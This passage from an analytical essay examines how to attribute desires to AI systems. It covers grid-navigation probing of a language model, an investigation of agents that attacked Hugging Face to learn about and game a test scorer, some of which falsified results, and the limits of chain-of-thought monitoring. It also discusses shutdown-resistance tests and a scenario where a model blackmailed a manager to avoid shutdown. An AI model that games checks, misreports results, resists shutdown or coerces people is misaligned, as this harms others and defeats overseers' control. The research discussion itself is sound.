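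They also answer objections they expected from the field. One is that capabilities are growing too fast for slow, careful studies. They concede that the analogy with apes fails here, since chimpanzees weren't improving every few months, and that early reports may sometimes be worth publishing, but they think researchers have come to favour speed too heavily. Another objection is that the stakes justify treating weak evidence as a warning. They reply that the importance of a danger should affect how we prepare for it, but not how likely we judge it to be. This seems the better policy, since a regulator can act on a 5% chance of disaster without treating it as 50%.

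### Testing behaviour and representations together

Arghal and colleagues tested a language model in grids instead of menacing stories. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI has released for anyone to run. They could calculate the best moves exactly and record the model's internal activity.

The model's moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and contained more walls. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the destination made no statistically significant difference. This is evidence against the model following a habit tied to particular directions, such as the CoinRun network's tendency to run right.

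The test with a useless key didn't show whether keys attracted the model or it had misjudged the task. A further test used a grid with two equally short routes and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the destination in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in a matching grid without the key. Since both routes were equally good, this looks more like attraction, though it doesn't rule out a misjudgement.

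Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activity. The better type, a small network, was right about 75% of the time before the model had written any reasoning. It located the model and the destination to within about two squares on average, even in the largest grids, but located walls poorly. A simpler probe, which only added up weighted values, was right 39% of the time on medium-sized grids, so the information was not stored in an easily readable form.

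These decoded maps suggest a different explanation for some of the model's mistakes. The model may still be aiming for the destination but have the grid wrong, much as a man who walks to a shop without knowing it is closed still wants milk. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, about 58% on average would have been right on the decoded one. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid. In the most maze-like grids, the figure was only 37%.

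The researchers also looked for plans. A probe predicted the model's next move 66% of the time after the model had written its reasoning, compared with 42% before. The probe was better at predicting the next five moves before the reasoning, but even then it got all five right only 7% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because a route across a grid often continues in the same direction.

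The evidence that the model used these maps is weaker than for the Sokoban network, which usually followed the new plan when Bush and colleagues changed its plan. Arghal and colleagues replaced the language model's activity with its activity on a grid where the agent or the destination was in a different place. This changed the model's choice of move only when they replaced every layer at once, at certain points in the text. Changing one layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model contains information about where it is going, but nobody has yet shown that it uses this particular record of the destination to choose its moves.

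### What motivated the Hugging Face agents

Outside the laboratory, investigators now have to say what agents wanted after something goes wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the program that would score the test, and less by a wish to steal the test's answers.

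They had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. To study motives, they took 100 agents that had joined the attack at its busiest time and had AI systems label the reason or reasons each one gave. Ninety-seven wrote about wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 about wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 about helping other agents.

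These labels overlap, so they can't show which motive mattered most. In a second classification, the main reason was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or earlier records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the two were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want earlier records to learn about the scorer. They also didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

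Part of the case doesn't depend on those labels. Many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, sometimes correctly, because the test included tasks with no valid solution. An agent that believes there is no legitimate answer has little reason to look for one, but it still has a reason to learn how the scorer works. Heyes and Dickinson wanted this kind of inference from belief to desire, although here the evidence for the belief also comes mainly from what the agents wrote.

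One of the investigators discussed the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where a commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task and influencing the scorer became one way to do so. This fits the main finding well, but it fits less well with agents that knowingly reduced their own chances of success to get information for the others. OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in some settings, and one of its researchers thought this training might explain that behavior. The investigators didn't examine the training, so they can't say whether the agents had come to care about other agents in general or were treating those agents' requests as instructions.

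### Written reasoning as evidence

The claim about motives rests heavily on the agents' written reasoning, often called a chain of thought. This reasoning can't be assumed to be a full explanation, because it can leave out what changed a model's answer. In experiments that Summerfield and colleagues review, researchers slipped models a hint about the answer to a question. The models often changed their answers to match the hint, but their reasoning mentioned it in only about 20% to 30% of those cases.

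But the experiments with hints show that a model's reasoning can leave out an influence. They are weaker evidence that a motive which repeatedly appears there had no effect. The Hugging Face agents also seemed not to expect the scorer to read their reasoning. They took an interest in altering the record of their actions but not the record of their thoughts, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on the content of their reasoning. The agents therefore had little apparent reason to write misleading thoughts for the scorer.

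The evidence is weaker than the number of agents suggests, because about 95% of those involved were copies of a single research model, and they read one another's messages. If one agent's account of why the attack was worthwhile spread to the rest, 97 agents giving the same reason would be closer to one independent report than to 97.

The AI analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents under investigation. Wijk and colleagues found that the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading, and in one case failed to make clear that an action was malicious. Around 7% of the records also contained results the agents had falsified. The investigators found small, obvious examples but could not rule out subtler ones.

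In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor. An investigation like the one into the July agents might therefore learn less from a newer model's reasoning, and would have to rely more on experiments. This doesn't weaken the evidence about the July agents, because the investigators could read their reasoning, though it was often terse and hard to interpret.

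The investigators couldn't rerun the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. With access, they could test their conclusion in a sealed simulation, much as psychologists test rats. They could give some agents a full description of the scorer before the test, give others the recorded solutions, and see which group lost interest in looking further. If information about the scorer was the main attraction, the first group should lose more interest. If both groups kept looking as much as before, the reasons the agents wrote down would not explain much of their behaviour.

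### Whether a language model can have desires

Philosophers disagree about whether even a successful test of this kind would show that a language model wants something. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein look for internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They think language models have internal representations, partly because of work on a model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal record of the board position, and when researchers changed that record, its predicted moves changed too. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that such states meet the main conditions of several rival theories of representation, including teleosemantics.

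They consider it an open question whether language models have dispositions to act that are stable enough for beliefs and desires. A disposition can stay the same while behaviour changes. An employee who ignores the fire alarm during an exam, but leaves at once when the examiner says that it is real, is ready both times to do what the situation seems to call for. Gemini's rise from 7% compliance to 100% in the shutdown tests, after a change in the instructions, therefore doesn't show that it lacks stable dispositions. Unlike a desire to survive, a desire to do what the user asked, combined with uncertainty about what that was, predicts Gemini's behaviour in all five versions of the test.

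Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue against attributing intentions to language models. Intending to do something usually involves more than wanting to do it. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone who intends to fly to Boston tomorrow has settled whether to go. She starts working out how to get to the airport and stops considering plans that would keep her at home. A person can want to go to Boston without any of this. One could therefore agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye about intentions and still think that a model has something like a desire.

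In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds imagine a game of twenty questions in which the model claims to have thought of an object. After some questions, the player gives up and asks what it was. The model names something that fits its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. Despite its claim, the model had apparently never settled on one object.

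This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot has committed to anything when it says "I intend to." The case is less clear for an agent that writes a plan before acting, because the plan stays in the text the model reads at every later step and can rule out alternatives, much as a shopping list does. If the model had written down "a teapot" at the start of the game, it would very probably have named a teapot at the end.

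Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a language model plays characters, and that its apparent wants belong to whichever character it is playing. Summerfield and colleagues make the same point by comparing the model to an actor. We can't learn what an actor wants, or how he will behave at home, from watching him play a dictator who locks up his opponents. Summerfield and colleagues apply this to a test by the AI company Anthropic, in which a model learned from fictional emails that a manager planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and threatened to expose the affair. The designers had removed the model's other ways to reach its goal, so they had in effect scripted most of what happened.

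Even if this view is right about who has the want, the behaviour can still do harm. Shanahan and colleagues themselves warn that a system playing a character who fears death could do as much damage as one that really feared it, if it can send emails and run programs. The actor analogy also fails in one important respect, because an actor stops playing the character when the play ends, whereas it is unclear when, if ever, a language model stops playing one.

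The script can't explain everything either. Palisade gave the models it tested the same instruction to allow shutdown, and GPT-5 always complied while Grok 4 usually didn't. The difference must come from something about the models, such as how their developers trained them. A defender of the role-play view could say that training gives each model a character that it plays by default. But if that character wants the same things across many tasks and instructions, we can predict the model's behaviour just as well by saying that the model wants them.

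An experimenter could test how far Grok 4's resistance to shutdown depends on the character it is playing. She could keep the maths problems and the shutdown message the same, and ask the model to play a cautious clerk in some runs and an ambitious inventor in others. If resistance varied with the role, it would make sense to attribute the want to the character. The character would explain very little if the model resisted at about the same rate in every role.
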